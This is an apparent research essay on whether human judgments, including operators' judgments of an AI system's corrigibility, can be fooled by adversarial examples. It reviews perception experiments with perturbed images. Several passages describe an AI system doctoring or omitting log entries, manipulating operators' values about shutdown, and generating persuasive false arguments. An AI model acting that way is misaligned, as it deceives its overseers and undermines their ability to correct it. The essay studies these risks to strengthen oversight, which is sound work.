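# Whether human concept judgments are adversarially robust, and what this means for corrigibility

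## What it means for a human judgment to be fooled

An adversarial example is an input that someone has searched for or constructed to make a judge, human or machine, get it wrong. Most research concerns machines, particularly image classifiers, which are programs, now mostly neural networks, that take the pixels of a photograph and return a label. A classifier that does as well as people on ordinary photographs may label a picture of a bear "truck" once a search program has changed each pixel too slightly for a viewer to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013, around the time networks began to match people on standard tests, as Goodfellow (2018) recounts in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. Ian Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial example" while co-writing their paper.

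People also sort things under concepts. They look at an animal and say "dog", or hear of a broken promise and say "wrong". Plans for keeping advanced AI under control often rely on a similar judgment about corrigibility. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to keep its operators informed and to accept their correction, modification and shutdown without resisting or manipulating them. Its operators are the people or groups entitled to correct it or shut it down. Many people who hear this description of corrigibility feel they could tell a corrigible system from an incorrigible one. The question is whether a case designed to fool people could make them misjudge whether something is a dog, wrong or corrigible, as the classifier misjudges the bear.

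### How the search works

A search program usually starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly. For every pixel, it computes whether a slightly lighter or darker value would raise the classifier's score for a wrong label. It shifts all the pixels slightly in the directions that raise that score, then repeats the process. The difference between the final image and the starting image is called the perturbation. Without a limit, the program could get the label "truck" by pasting in a truck, so researchers set a perturbation budget, which is the largest change the search may make. They measure the change with a norm, a rule that turns many pixel changes into one number.

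Two norms for measuring the size of a perturbation recur in this literature. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a perturbation changes one by 0.03, another by 0.04 and the rest not at all, its L-infinity norm is 0.04 and its L2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The two norms can differ much more when a perturbation changes every value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and a change of 0.01 to each of them has an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 3.9. For comparison, two photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, typically lie about 130 apart in L2, according to the 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*.

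*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) formally defines when an adversarial search succeeds. Let f be the classifier, i an image with correct label l, δ the perturbation and ε the budget. An untargeted search succeeds if f(i + δ) ≠ l while the norm of δ stays within ε. A targeted search fixes a wrong label t beforehand and succeeds only if f(i + δ) = t within the same budget. The paper shows a photograph of bananas that a common network, ResNet-50, labels as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile, depending on the perturbation, with no pixel changed by more than 0.01. Targeted search is harder, but it is often what an attacker needs. Goodfellow's example is a face-recognition lock, where an intruder must be mistaken for someone with access, not just for someone else. Passing off incorrigible conduct as corrigible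 would likewise be a targeted attack.

All this requires access to the network's internals, which nobody has for a brain. Human judgments can still be tested because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made against one judge also misleads another that the search had no access to. Goodfellow reports an experiment in which researchers optimized images against four networks together. A fifth network, which the search had not used, labelled at most 6% of them correctly.

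A judge, human or machine, is adversarially robust if its verdicts stay right even when someone searches, within stated limits, for inputs that make them wrong. Accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to robustness. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines a standard network, trained only on ordinary images, that labelled 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly but 0% once an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, roughly 3% of the scale. A robust network is also trained on adversarially perturbed images, which makes small perturbations less likely to mislead it.

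### Against what can a person be wrong?

In practice, a classifier is wrong when people would label the input differently. This standard doesn't work when the judge is a person. If human usage determines what "dog" means, it is hard to see how people could be wrong about what counts as a dog.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, had to define a mistaken human judgment before they could test whether images made to fool neural networks also sway people who see them for a fraction of a second. They say that an adversarial example is meant to cause a mistake, and that a mistake is not the same as a disagreement with human judgment. For example, whether a number is prime has a correct answer, which hurried people will often miss. The correct answer is less clear for a perturbed photograph, because it no longer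 records a real scene. They therefore use a working rule that a judgment of the altered image is mistaken if it differs from the label people gave the unaltered one. They also reject the common belief that an adversarial perturbation must be invisible. That requirement would rule out adversarial examples for people by definition, since changing what a person takes a picture to show changes what the person perceives.

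To call a human judgment mistaken, we have to compare it with a reference verdict. This could be, for example, the unaltered image's label, what the same person would say with more time, what other people agree on, or what the person would say if fully informed. A claim that people are or are not robust means little unless we know which of these it relies on.

**The original label** is the easiest to obtain, and the search cannot corrupt it because it exists before the search begins. Using it assumes that the perturbation was too small to change what the picture shows. Norms measure this only roughly. In a collection of handwritten digits that Goodfellow examined, the closest 4 and 9 are 2.83 apart in L2, while a 4 with a layer of random noise is 4.8 from the clean 4. An L2 limit large enough to allow the noisy 4 therefore also allows a real 9, and a person who correctly answered "9" would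 count as fooled. The L-infinity norm orders these cases correctly (0.3 for the noise, 0.76 for the closest pair of different digits) because it stops the search from concentrating the whole change on one pen stroke.

Photographs pose another problem because one picture can have several correct labels. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), crowd workers who saw the whole pictures accepted 22% of the labels that networks had given to adversarial images, in many cases because the labeled object was in the picture. For written accounts of an AI system's conduct, there is no accepted norm for measuring the size of an edit. Inserting "not" is a tiny edit, but it can reverse the correct verdict.

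**The same person's view with more time** can show that a hasty judgment was wrong by that person's own standards. Elsayed and colleagues use this test to support the original label. Their perturbations generally did not change the answers of viewers with no time limit, so they concluded that they had fooled hurried viewers without changing the picture's true class. The test cannot detect errors that persist with more time. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that anyone who wants to fool unhurried people will need a better source of truth than human labelling. They also leave open why unhurried viewers got these images right. Such viewers may be more robust in general, or they may be just as vulnerable, but to images that a search against present networks does not produce.

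When there is no original image to supply the correct label, **other people's agreement** serves as the standard for whether someone was fooled. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, each selected because two robust networks gave it different labels. None was based on a labelled photograph. Sixty people chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten of them judged each picture. The majority among the other nine predicted a given person's choice 85 to 87% of the time. The networks used to select the pictures predicted it at about chance level, even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

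Agreement among most viewers is enough to show that a network's classification is out of line with human usage, but not that the majority is right. If a search exploited a quirk of one viewer, that viewer would disagree with the group. But if it exploited something common to all human vision, everyone could make the same error and agreement would still be high. Reznik and colleagues say they cannot tell whether individual people have vulnerabilities like the networks', since nobody has found a practical way to target a single human observer as they targeted each network.

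**The person's view when fully informed** is what the person would conclude if they knew every relevant fact, including how someone selected the case and what the selection left out. It seems the most fitting of the four for moral concepts and for corrigibility. An operator who approves an AI system's report, but would withdraw the approval on learning what the report omitted, has made a mistake in the ordinary sense. However, nobody can observe this fully informed view. An experimenter can only disclose some facts and see whether the judgment changes. A change is some evidence of an earlier error, but a judgment that stays the same might still have changed with the next fact. Whoever picks the facts and their order can also steer the outcome, so disclosure may itself be a means of attack.

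Different concepts in corrigibility rely on different references. Whether a system stopped when its operator told it to, and whether a log omits something the system did, are matters of fact independent of anyone's opinion, much like whether a number is prime, so an operator can be wrong about either. Manipulation here means illegitimate influence on a person's beliefs or wishes, and people dispute where it begins and informing or advising ends. The facts in a log can't settle that dispute, so judgments of manipulation have to be checked against other people's agreement or the informed view, both of which have weaknesses.

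### Hard images, ambiguous images and illusions

Wichmann and Geirhos object strongly to treating every human misreading as proof that human concepts have adversarial examples. They distinguish adversarial examples from hard images, on which people are likely to make errors anyway, and from ambiguous images, such as the duck-rabbit drawing, which support two readings. Visual illusions do involve a gap between perception and reality, but they depend on very particular arrangements, such as the Necker cube, a line drawing whose depth seems to flip. Machine adversarial examples are alarming because they are general, in that a search can start from any image and reach any label through a tiny change. Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that nothing this general exists for people. To refute them, someone would have to make viewers choose "crocodile" over "banana" for the banana photograph, shown at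 the centre of vision for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, with no pixel changed by more than 0.01.

In the experiments of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), people could often pick out the label that a network had given to an adversarial image. This doesn't show that the images fooled them, because a person can guess what a machine would answer without believing the answer.

Goodfellow prefers a broader definition, in which an adversarial example is any input that somebody designed or chose to cause a mistake. It needs no small perturbation and no original image. He counts a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, because he went out of his way to find a setting that would defeat the classifier. He defines a mistake as a departure from correct behaviour itself. Human labellers may be the best available approximation to that standard, he says, but "human perception is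 not the definition of truth".

The wider usage is the relevant one for corrigibility, because an AI system that writes reports and arguments for its operators isn't limited to a 1% budget and can choose among all the reports it could write. It is then useful to distinguish ordinary cases, which people meet in everyday life, from optimized cases, which a search has selected for their effect on a judge. An illusion that an illustrator finds by accident is an ordinary case, while the most misleading of a million generated drawings is an optimized one. Under the wider usage, however, the existence of human adversarial examples is close to trivial, and the interesting facts are how bad the errors are and how much search it takes to find them.

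By one measure, an error is worse the farther it lies from the true line between two categories. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied networks on an artificial visual task where they knew exactly where that line was. Ordinary test errors clustered near it, on images that people also find difficult. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere, including on images that no person would get wrong. When they limited the search to the kind of images the task produces, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and most of the rest lay near the line. An operator's errors about corrigibility could follow either pattern. If the alignment researcher Paul Christiano is right that the distinction is crisp, with a gap between corrigible and incorrigible conduct, then the line's exact position does not matter and errors near it would do limited harm. Errors far from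 the line would do harm whether or not the distinction is crisp.

### Misled judges and changed values

An operator can come to approve of the wrong thing in two ways. In the first, an AI system doctors a log and the operator approves it because it looks clean. The operator still cares about oversight as much as before, so seeing the true log would correct the judgment. In the second, the system spends months persuading the operator not to care whether anyone can shut it down. The operator may have no false beliefs about any log, and would sincerely give the same answer with more time or all the facts. Reference standards that rely on the person's own later view don't work in this case, because the attack has changed that person's values. To call the result a mistake, one has to give some authority to the operator's earlier self, or to the values the operator would have reached by a better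 process.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes on AI safety, raised the second kind of worry in 2018. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on adversarial examples and on inputs unlike their training data, and he saw no reason to expect human values to be exempt. He suggested that people may behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs and badly everywhere around it, which is a stronger claim than that they have occasional blind spots. An AI system could push them out of that region without being hostile. It might give people power faster than their moral thinking can develop, or offer pleasures that part of their motivation cannot resist. While sincerely trying to learn what they want, it might also produce very persuasive but false moral arguments, in effect searching for adversarial examples against their values.

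Salvatore and colleagues give an example of such a judge, a standard image-classification network. They repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted it until the network assigned the result to a class with over 90% confidence. The images it classified as cats, for example, varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied along about 10 by the same measure. Almost none of the images that the network confidently classifies as cats are ones a person would call a cat. However, the human side of the comparison is based on natural photographs and does not cover every image that a search could get people to accept. The result therefore leaves open whether people resemble the network in this respect, which is what Dai's claim is about.

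A respondent to Dai objected that a classifier can be wrong because human judgment provides an external standard, but a value system has no such standard unless there is an objective morality. On this view, a value system is its own ground truth, so it cannot misjudge a case by its own measure. The respondent added that basic values are arbitrary, in that no further reason supports them, and that people facing two utterly alien situations would more likely be indifferent than rank them at random.

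Dai conceded that he had no formal account but offered two arguments. First, he argued that people already treat some of their values as less arbitrary than others. A value learned in familiar circumstances, or one with a deep philosophical justification, is less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain, and random extrapolations to unfamiliar situations are more like the value caused by the cosmic ray. Philosophical reasoning might then show which extrapolations to trust. Second, he argued that values apply to a person's mental model of the world rather than directly to the physical world, and that the process that builds this model can fail. His example is a charity that achieves little but appeals strongly to whatever mental process people use to judge how much good they are doing.

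The point about mental models is the stronger of the two, because it turns many apparent errors of value into errors of fact. The donor who wants to help but funds something useless has made a mistake that evidence can expose. The point does not cover the operator whose values have really changed. For that case, Dai needs the ranking of values by arbitrariness, which the objector had already questioned. Another respondent argued that either people can never identify the cases where their values go wrong, which makes the problem hopeless, or they can, which means they were immune all along. The second conclusion does not follow, because a person may recognise a mistake next year, or recognise it when someone else makes it, and still act on it today. Whether careful reasoning usually catches such cases in time is an empirical question.

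### How rare errors stay hidden

It remains to explain how a concept could have such flaws without its users noticing. Suppose a person misjudges one case in a million, and meets 10,000 cases of the concept in a lifetime. The chance of never meeting a misjudged one is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.99.

The person will almost certainly go through life with a clean record, and the concept will feel perfectly clear. Now let a search program go through ten million cases from the same population, with no idea where the errors are. Its chance of finding at least one is

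1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−10) ≈ 0.99995,

and on average it finds ten.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent draws from one population, that the error rate is the same throughout, and that the searcher can tell when it has found an error. The first two assumptions make the judge look harder to fool than it is. A real attacker can draw from unusual cases, where errors may be far more common, and, as Goodfellow points out, can keep sending the single input that worked. An attacker also doesn't have to search at random. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. The network made no errors on ten million random samples, but inspecting its learned boundary showed that it cut through the spheres in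 places, so misclassified points had to exist.

The third assumption favours a human judge. At one verdict a second, ten million verdicts would take 116 days without sleep, and the answers would drift with fatigue and with what the person had seen before. An attacker would need a model to stand in for the person, and would have to hope that what misleads the model also misleads the person. The error rate of one in a million is only a supposition. A record of 10,000 judgments without an error rules out, at 95% confidence, error rates above about one in 3,300, but it cannot distinguish a rate of one in a million from a rate of zero.

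## Experiments with images made to fool standard networks

Several research groups have used standard networks in place of people to search for misleading images, then shown those images to volunteers. The images influence people, but far less than they influence networks, and in several of the experiments the influence doesn't amount to a mistake.

### A glimpse of a perturbed picture

Elsayed and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs into three pairs of familiar classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbage. They adjusted photographs of one class, say cats, to make ten networks label them as the other class in the pair, and threw out any picture that failed to fool all ten. They placed a "retinal layer" in front of the networks, a filter that blurs a picture more towards its edges, as the eye does. This kept the search from relying on fine detail that a viewer would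 never see. The largest change to a pixel value was 32 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, about twelve times the limit for the banana photograph described earlier. Viewers could see the resulting pattern on the screen.

Thirty-eight people took part. On each trial, a picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns for 20 milliseconds each. Psychologists use such patterns, called masks, to cut short the brain's processing of what came before. The subject then had just over two seconds to press one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". The time limits were meant to make a small effect easier to detect, since people with time to look rarely confuse cats with dogs. They were also meant to limit the brain's use of feedback between visual areas, which researchers believe a brief glimpse does, so that its processing would be more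 like that of a network that passes information only forward.

Any strong pattern laid over a photograph makes it harder to read, so lower accuracy on perturbed photographs than on clean ones would prove little. The subjects therefore also saw photographs with the same perturbation turned upside down. Flipping preserves the pattern's values, strength and texture, but the pattern no longer lines up with the animal underneath. The flipped pattern hardly affects networks, and it produced the intended wrong label in at most 1.5% of cases on two networks that the search had not used. If people do worse with the upright pattern than with the flipped one, the presence of a strong pattern can't alone explain the difference.

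The flipped control leaves another explanation open. An upright perturbation may obscure exactly the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, so that viewers have to guess. They would then be wrong half the time, even if the perturbation did nothing to make a cat look like a dog, so 12 more unreadable pictures per 100 would be enough to produce 6 extra errors. Elsayed and colleagues addressed this with a fourth condition, in which neither answer was right. For example, they might show an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", with a slightly larger budget of 40 levels, and the subject still had to press "cat" or "dog". Obscuring an aeroplane's features gives subjects no reason to prefer one button. If they favour the targeted class, the preference has to come from something the perturbation added.

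Both effects appeared. Subjects made more mistakes with upright perturbations than with flipped ones, although the difference for spiders and snakes was only just statistically significant. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a paper with many of the same authors, put the average increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. One of the two networks outside the search correctly labelled 85 to 93% of the flipped pictures, depending on the pair, but only 9 to 13% of the upright ones. The effect also varied between people. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 subjects were less accurate with the upright pattern than with the flipped one.

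When neither answer was right, subjects chose the targeted class more often than chance in all three pairs. The preference was small. Feng puts it at 1 to 5 percentage points in online notes on the paper.

Neither result alone shows that the perturbation made people mistake one animal for another. People made avoidable mistakes in the ordinary adversarial condition, but some could have been guesses, because the perturbation may have degraded the picture. The condition with no right answer isolates the perturbation's pull towards a particular class, but because subjects could only answer wrongly, it doesn't show how often that pull would outweigh the evidence of a visible cat. Together, the results make it likely that people sometimes misperceived the animal, but how often is uncertain.

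### What more time changes

Elsayed and colleagues had only weak evidence that their images don't fool people who aren't rushed. They invited readers to look at the printed examples and surveyed 13 people by email about a spider image that rushed subjects had often mistaken for a snake.

Elsayed and colleagues also sorted the trials with no right answer by response speed. The preference for the targeted class was significant only among the quick answers. This could mean that extra thought undoes the effect, but the subjects set their own pace, so a perturbation that worked well may have made them confident and therefore quick. Elsayed and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the spiders and snakes, which drew both the fastest answers and the strongest preference.

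Veerabadran and colleagues ran a better test, giving the cat and dog task to 50 people online with no time limit. These subjects mislabelled 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the controls. A gap of 4.6 points therefore remained with unlimited viewing, within the range the team had found for brief viewing across all three pairs. They concede that the large perturbation may have partly hidden the animal, and that this may also explain some of the brief-viewing effect. An error rate of 8.9% on the controls is high for telling cats from dogs with no time limit. Perturbations this large may make a photograph hard to read even when the perturbation is flipped, or some subjects may not have been paying attention.

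This weakens the case for using the original label as the reference verdict for at least some of the pictures, because that case depended on unhurried viewers still agreeing with the label. If a picture no longer has the features that identify a cat, someone who answers "dog" isn't misapplying the concept of a cat.

More time helps only if the evidence for the right answer is still available. Likewise, an operator with a week to study an AI system's log may find an inconsistency, but can't recover an entry that the system left out and that can't be inferred from the rest of the log.

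### Two versions of one picture

To avoid large perturbations and short glimpses, Veerabadran and colleagues showed subjects two versions of the same picture side by side and asked which looked more like a given class, such as a cat or a bottle. The pictures stayed on the screen until the subject answered. Both versions showed the same object, so subjects couldn't choose between them based on the object itself. The perturbations were 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. Each subject answered 96 such questions, plus eight with an obvious answer to catch people who weren't looking.

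They ran three experiments of this kind because each left another explanation open. The table uses "cat" as an example and gives the bias as the amount above the 50% expected by chance.

| The two versions | Question | People | Bias, in percentage points (95% interval) | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat perturbed to look more cat-like to networks, and the same cat perturbed to look less so | Which is more cat-like? | 389 | 3 to 5 | One version may simply be sharper |
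| Some other object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with the perturbation mirrored | Which is more cat-like? | 396 | 5 to 7 | One version may look more distorted |
| Some other object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? Or: which is more truck-like? | 389 | 5 to 7 | People may interpret such an odd question in different ways |

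The experiment with the cat and truck perturbations is the most convincing. People gave different answers about the same pair of pictures depending on the question, so a general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture can't explain the result. For the mirrored perturbations, a further check showed that people did see the adversarial versions as more distorted, but that this didn't explain their choices. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation and appeared in every class tested. It was still detectable with a perturbation of 2 levels, less than 1% of the scale.

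At that size, people in the experiment with two target classes made the choice the networks would make on 52% of trials, about two percentage points above chance. A network that was not used in the search did so on 85.3%.

This is a much smaller effect than making someone call an elephant a clock. If a person's impression of which version is more clock-like varies from one comparison to the next along a normal curve, a 52% rate corresponds to a shift of only 0.05 standard deviations. When two versions of a picture are nearly identical, a very slight influence can settle the choice. To make someone call an elephant a clock, a perturbation would have to overcome everything in the picture that looks like an elephant. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed single perturbed pictures and asked directly what they were, people made relatively few errors, even at 16 levels.

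The paired task also has no answer that counts as a mistake. A subject who finds one of two omelettes slightly more cat-like still knows that both are omelettes, and there is no reference verdict to check the answer against. The experiments show that people are sensitive to some of the patterns that mislead networks, but don't meet Wichmann and Geirhos's challenge with the banana photograph, although the 2-level perturbations stayed within its limit on pixel changes.

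The size of the effect also depends on which network stands in for the human viewer. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which apply small local filters across a picture, with perturbations from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of it directly and rely somewhat more on shape. When people were asked which of two perturbed versions looked more like the target class, they reliably preferred the one from the self-attention networks. The simulated retina that Elsayed and colleagues had thought important was not essential. The 52% figure is therefore not an upper limit on what a search could achieve with a better model of the viewer, and perturbations made on robust networks have much larger effects.

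None of these experiments had participants make an evaluative judgment, such as how trustworthy a face looks. Elsayed and colleagues speculated in 2018 that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the face seem more or less trustworthy. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues still listed this as an open question. They had shown that a perturbation can make a picture look slightly more like a cat, but not that one can make a person or an AI system look more honest.

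### Guessing a machine's label

*Humans can decipher adversarial images*, by the psychologists Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone, seems at first to show a much stronger effect. Many of the images were patterns produced by an evolutionary search, such as a round golden blob that a network confidently labelled "bagel". Subjects had to guess which label the machine had given each pattern. With two labels to choose from, they picked the machine's label 74% of the time. With all 48 labels on the screen, about nine in ten subjects picked the machine's label more often than chance.

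That last figure overstates how much people agreed with the network. Someone who matches 48 patterns to 48 labels blindly will agree with the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who agreed at least twice, plus half of those who agreed exactly once. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated that 45% of blindfolded subjects would appear to agree with the network by this method. When they reanalysed the data, the average rate of agreement was about 10%, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 subjects agreed with the network on half of the patterns.

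Dujmović and colleagues also suspected that subjects were eliminating implausible labels. One pattern, which the network classified as a volcano, contained a fluorescent orange curve. If the alternatives are random, "volcano" may be the only label related to an orange curve. The researchers instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives. Across ten patterns with alternatives chosen this way, subjects agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. Chance was 25%. The network had been over 99% confident in its label when choosing from 1,000.

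Zhou and Firestone had anticipated the worry about easy alternatives. In one experiment they offered only the network's first and second choices, and people still preferred the first, about 62% of the time by the later reanalysis. Dujmović and colleagues reply that when a network is nearly certain of its first choice, its second may not be the alternative that people find most tempting. They also generated their own static-like pictures to fool two networks. People agreed with the networks only at chance level, and no single picture produced agreement significantly above chance. When they tested pictures that at least nine of ten networks had labeled the same way, and offered competing labels, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance.

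Much of the dispute is about how to measure agreement. The 74% depends on random rival labels, and the 28.5% depends on rival labels that the experimenters chose to be hard, so neither is the natural rate at which people agree with machines. Both sets of results fit the idea that people notice crude features in these patterns, such as a colour or a curve, which narrow the options but don't identify a single label. The pictures that left people at chance suggest that some searches for fooling images find features that networks use and people ignore.

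Even perfect agreement would not have shown that the patterns fooled anyone, because Zhou and Firestone told most of the subjects to think like a machine. In one version, they didn't mention a machine and just asked "What is this?", and the results were much the same. But the subjects still had to choose one of 48 labels and couldn't answer "a golden blob". Zhou and Firestone distinguish looking like a thing from looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. They think it unlikely that their subjects truly recognised most of the pictures.

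The contrast is clearest in their experiment with altered handwritten digits, where each picture did have a correct label and subjects had to ignore it and say which other digit the machine had classified it as. A person who can see that a figure is a 4, and can also see why a machine would classify it as a 7, has withstood the attack and understood it. This skill would help protect an operator reading a misleading report.

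### What errors in random noise imply

The experiments so far tested particular perturbations on people. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) offers a more general reason to expect adversarial examples. It relates a judge's errors on randomly corrupted pictures to the distance to the nearest error that a search could find.

Take a clean picture and add independent random noise to each of its n pixel values, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Suppose first that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, like a wall, and lies at distance d from the clean picture. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the wall can carry the picture across it. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation s, however many pixels there are. If μ is the share of noisy pictures that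 the judge gets wrong, then

d = −s Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33, so the wall is 2.33s away.

The noise is far longer than the distance to the decision boundary, because it also moves the picture in every direction that runs along the boundary. Its typical length is s√n, which is 388s for a 224 by 224 colour picture with 150,528 values. A judge who errs on 1% of random perturbations of that length therefore has an error only 2.33s from the clean picture, about 167 times closer. Random noise almost never points straight at this error, but a search can find it.

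Ford and colleagues found that the formula roughly predicts how close a real network's errors lie, even though real networks don't have flat boundaries. In one example, random noise of typical length 31.4 led a network to label a photograph "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189.

For boundaries of any shape, they use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let E be any set of pictures that the judge gets wrong, and suppose that a noisy version of the clean picture falls in E with probability μ, where 0 < μ < 1/2. The median distance from the noisy versions to E is then at most −sΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before, with equality when the boundary is flat. With a 1% error rate, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within 2.33s of an error.

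The theorem doesn't bound the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error. A judge could read a picture correctly until the noise vector exceeds a certain length, and always fail beyond it. With 150,528 values, nearly all noise vectors have lengths within about 2s of 388s, so a cut-off at 389.6s would produce errors 1% of the time. A typical noisy picture would then be about 1.6s from an error, as the theorem requires. The clean picture would be 389.6s from the nearest error, so a search limited to small changes to it would find none.

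Veerabadran and colleagues take the argument to cover any classifier, human or machine. They infer that people may inevitably have adversarial examples because people sometimes make mistakes, though these examples need not be the ones that fool networks. The geometry holds for any fixed set of pictures, but a person's answers to the same picture can vary. Someone who blinks or presses the wrong button on a random 1% of trials has a 1% error rate, even if there is no picture they would usually get wrong. If E contains only the pictures that a person misjudges more often than not, it may be empty, and the theorem then gives no bound.

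Ford and colleagues also assume that noise leaves the correct label unchanged. This is reasonable for light noise, but light noise rarely causes people to make mistakes. Noise heavy enough to cause mistakes may have destroyed the evidence for the label, and then it is unclear what people got wrong. If noise does cause mistakes without changing the correct label, the theorem implies that many noisy pictures are close to ones people would mislabel, but those noisy pictures may already be hard to recognize. It doesn't show that a clear photograph of an elephant has a near-copy that people would call a clock. It applies even less to an operator's judgment of a written report, because text has no agreed equivalent of adding a little normally distributed noise to each pixel value.

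Measurements on people could narrow the gap for pictures. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) proposes a study in which people would label pictures, some with optimized perturbations and others with random noise of the same L2 length, and could answer "cannot tell". That option would help distinguish people who saw the wrong object from people who saw nothing they could name, which the two-button experiments could not do. The paper describes its present figures as "proxies, not human data".

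## Experiments with images made on robust networks

People respond only slightly to perturbations made on standard networks. This could be because people are hard to fool, or because standard networks are poor stand-ins for people. To find out which, researchers repeated the search for perturbations on robust networks, and the effects on people became very large.

### Why the changes look meaningful

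Ordinary training adjusts a network's internal settings, θ, to make its labels for the training photographs as accurate as possible. Adversarial training puts a search for misleading images inside that process. It looks for the settings that achieve

min over θ of the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where x is a training photograph, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner search finds the most damaging perturbation δ within the budget ε. The outer step then adjusts the network to give the right label anyway.

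Many patterns in a photograph help to tell cats from dogs. Some are faint regularities in the pixels that a tiny change can reverse. Others, such as the shape of the ears, take a much larger change. A standard network can use both kinds, so a search for small changes can fool it by reversing the faint patterns. Adversarial training makes the faint patterns nearly useless, because its inner search keeps reversing them. The network then has to rely on patterns that survive small changes, and changing its label requires altering those patterns. If people rely on the same patterns, the alteration will mean something to them too. The training doesn't guarantee this overlap, since the only human judgments it uses are the labels.

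*Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) offers some evidence for the overlap. McNeal and Ratan Murty fitted networks to existing brain scans of four people to predict how strongly regions that respond to faces, places or bodies would react to a picture. They then searched for perturbations that changed the prediction by a fixed amount. With standard networks, the required change was too small to see. With robust networks, it was larger and easy to interpret. Perturbations aimed at the face region made the picture look more like a face or less like one, and those meant to excite the place region turned people into parts of the background. These perturbations also shifted the predictions of other networks by more than their size alone could explain. Nobody was scanned while looking at the perturbed pictures, so the effect on real brains remains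 a prediction.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) also provides direct evidence that people can recognize such images. Participants classified images synthesized on a robust network more accurately than those synthesized on its standard counterpart.

### Nine animals and a budget of 30

The main experiment is in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023). The researchers used photographs from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. They used four versions of ResNet-50 to find perturbations to these photographs. One version was standard, and the other three were adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, the researchers made one perturbation to push the network away from the correct label and one to push it towards each of the other eight categories.

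The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared at the centre of vision for 200 milliseconds, with no masking image afterwards. Nine category buttons then appeared in random positions, and the subject chose the one that best described the picture, with no time limit. Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle. The researchers used errors on these trials to estimate how often each subject answered without paying attention, and corrected the results for this.

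The largest budget in the "low-norm" range was an L2 norm of 30, a little under a quarter of the typical distance of about 130 between two natural photographs. Spread evenly, a perturbation of this size would change every pixel value by 0.077, or about 20 levels out of 255. Random noise of the same size hardly affects people. Their error rate was 13.4% with the noise and 11.6% on clean photographs, according to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

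When the search used the network trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of people's reports no longer named the original animal. Perturbations of the same size from the standard network had almost no effect, so the size of the change can't explain the result. In the targeted version, people chose the prescribed category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. As a further control, blending each photograph with a random picture of the target animal, within the same budget, did not make people choose the target more often than at baseline.

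The 90% figure is less informative than the 60% one. If the perturbation had made every picture unreadable, people guessing at random would have missed the original category eight times in nine, or 89% of the time. The correction for inattention wouldn't remove these guesses, because it relies on shapes that anyone can recognize. But random guessing would produce the prescribed category only 11% of the time, and people looking at clean photographs would choose it about 1.5% of the time on average, since their 11.6% error rate is spread over eight wrong answers. The targeted perturbations must therefore have added something that looked like the target animal.

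The effect did not depend on using photographs like those in the network's training data. The success rate was 51% for photographs of the same animals from a different source and 55% for assorted pictures from the internet and social media. The rate reached 70% when the search started from random noise, although for some animals the results often didn't look convincing. The method also worked for nine new target animals, including koalas, lobsters and zebras, though somewhat less well on average.

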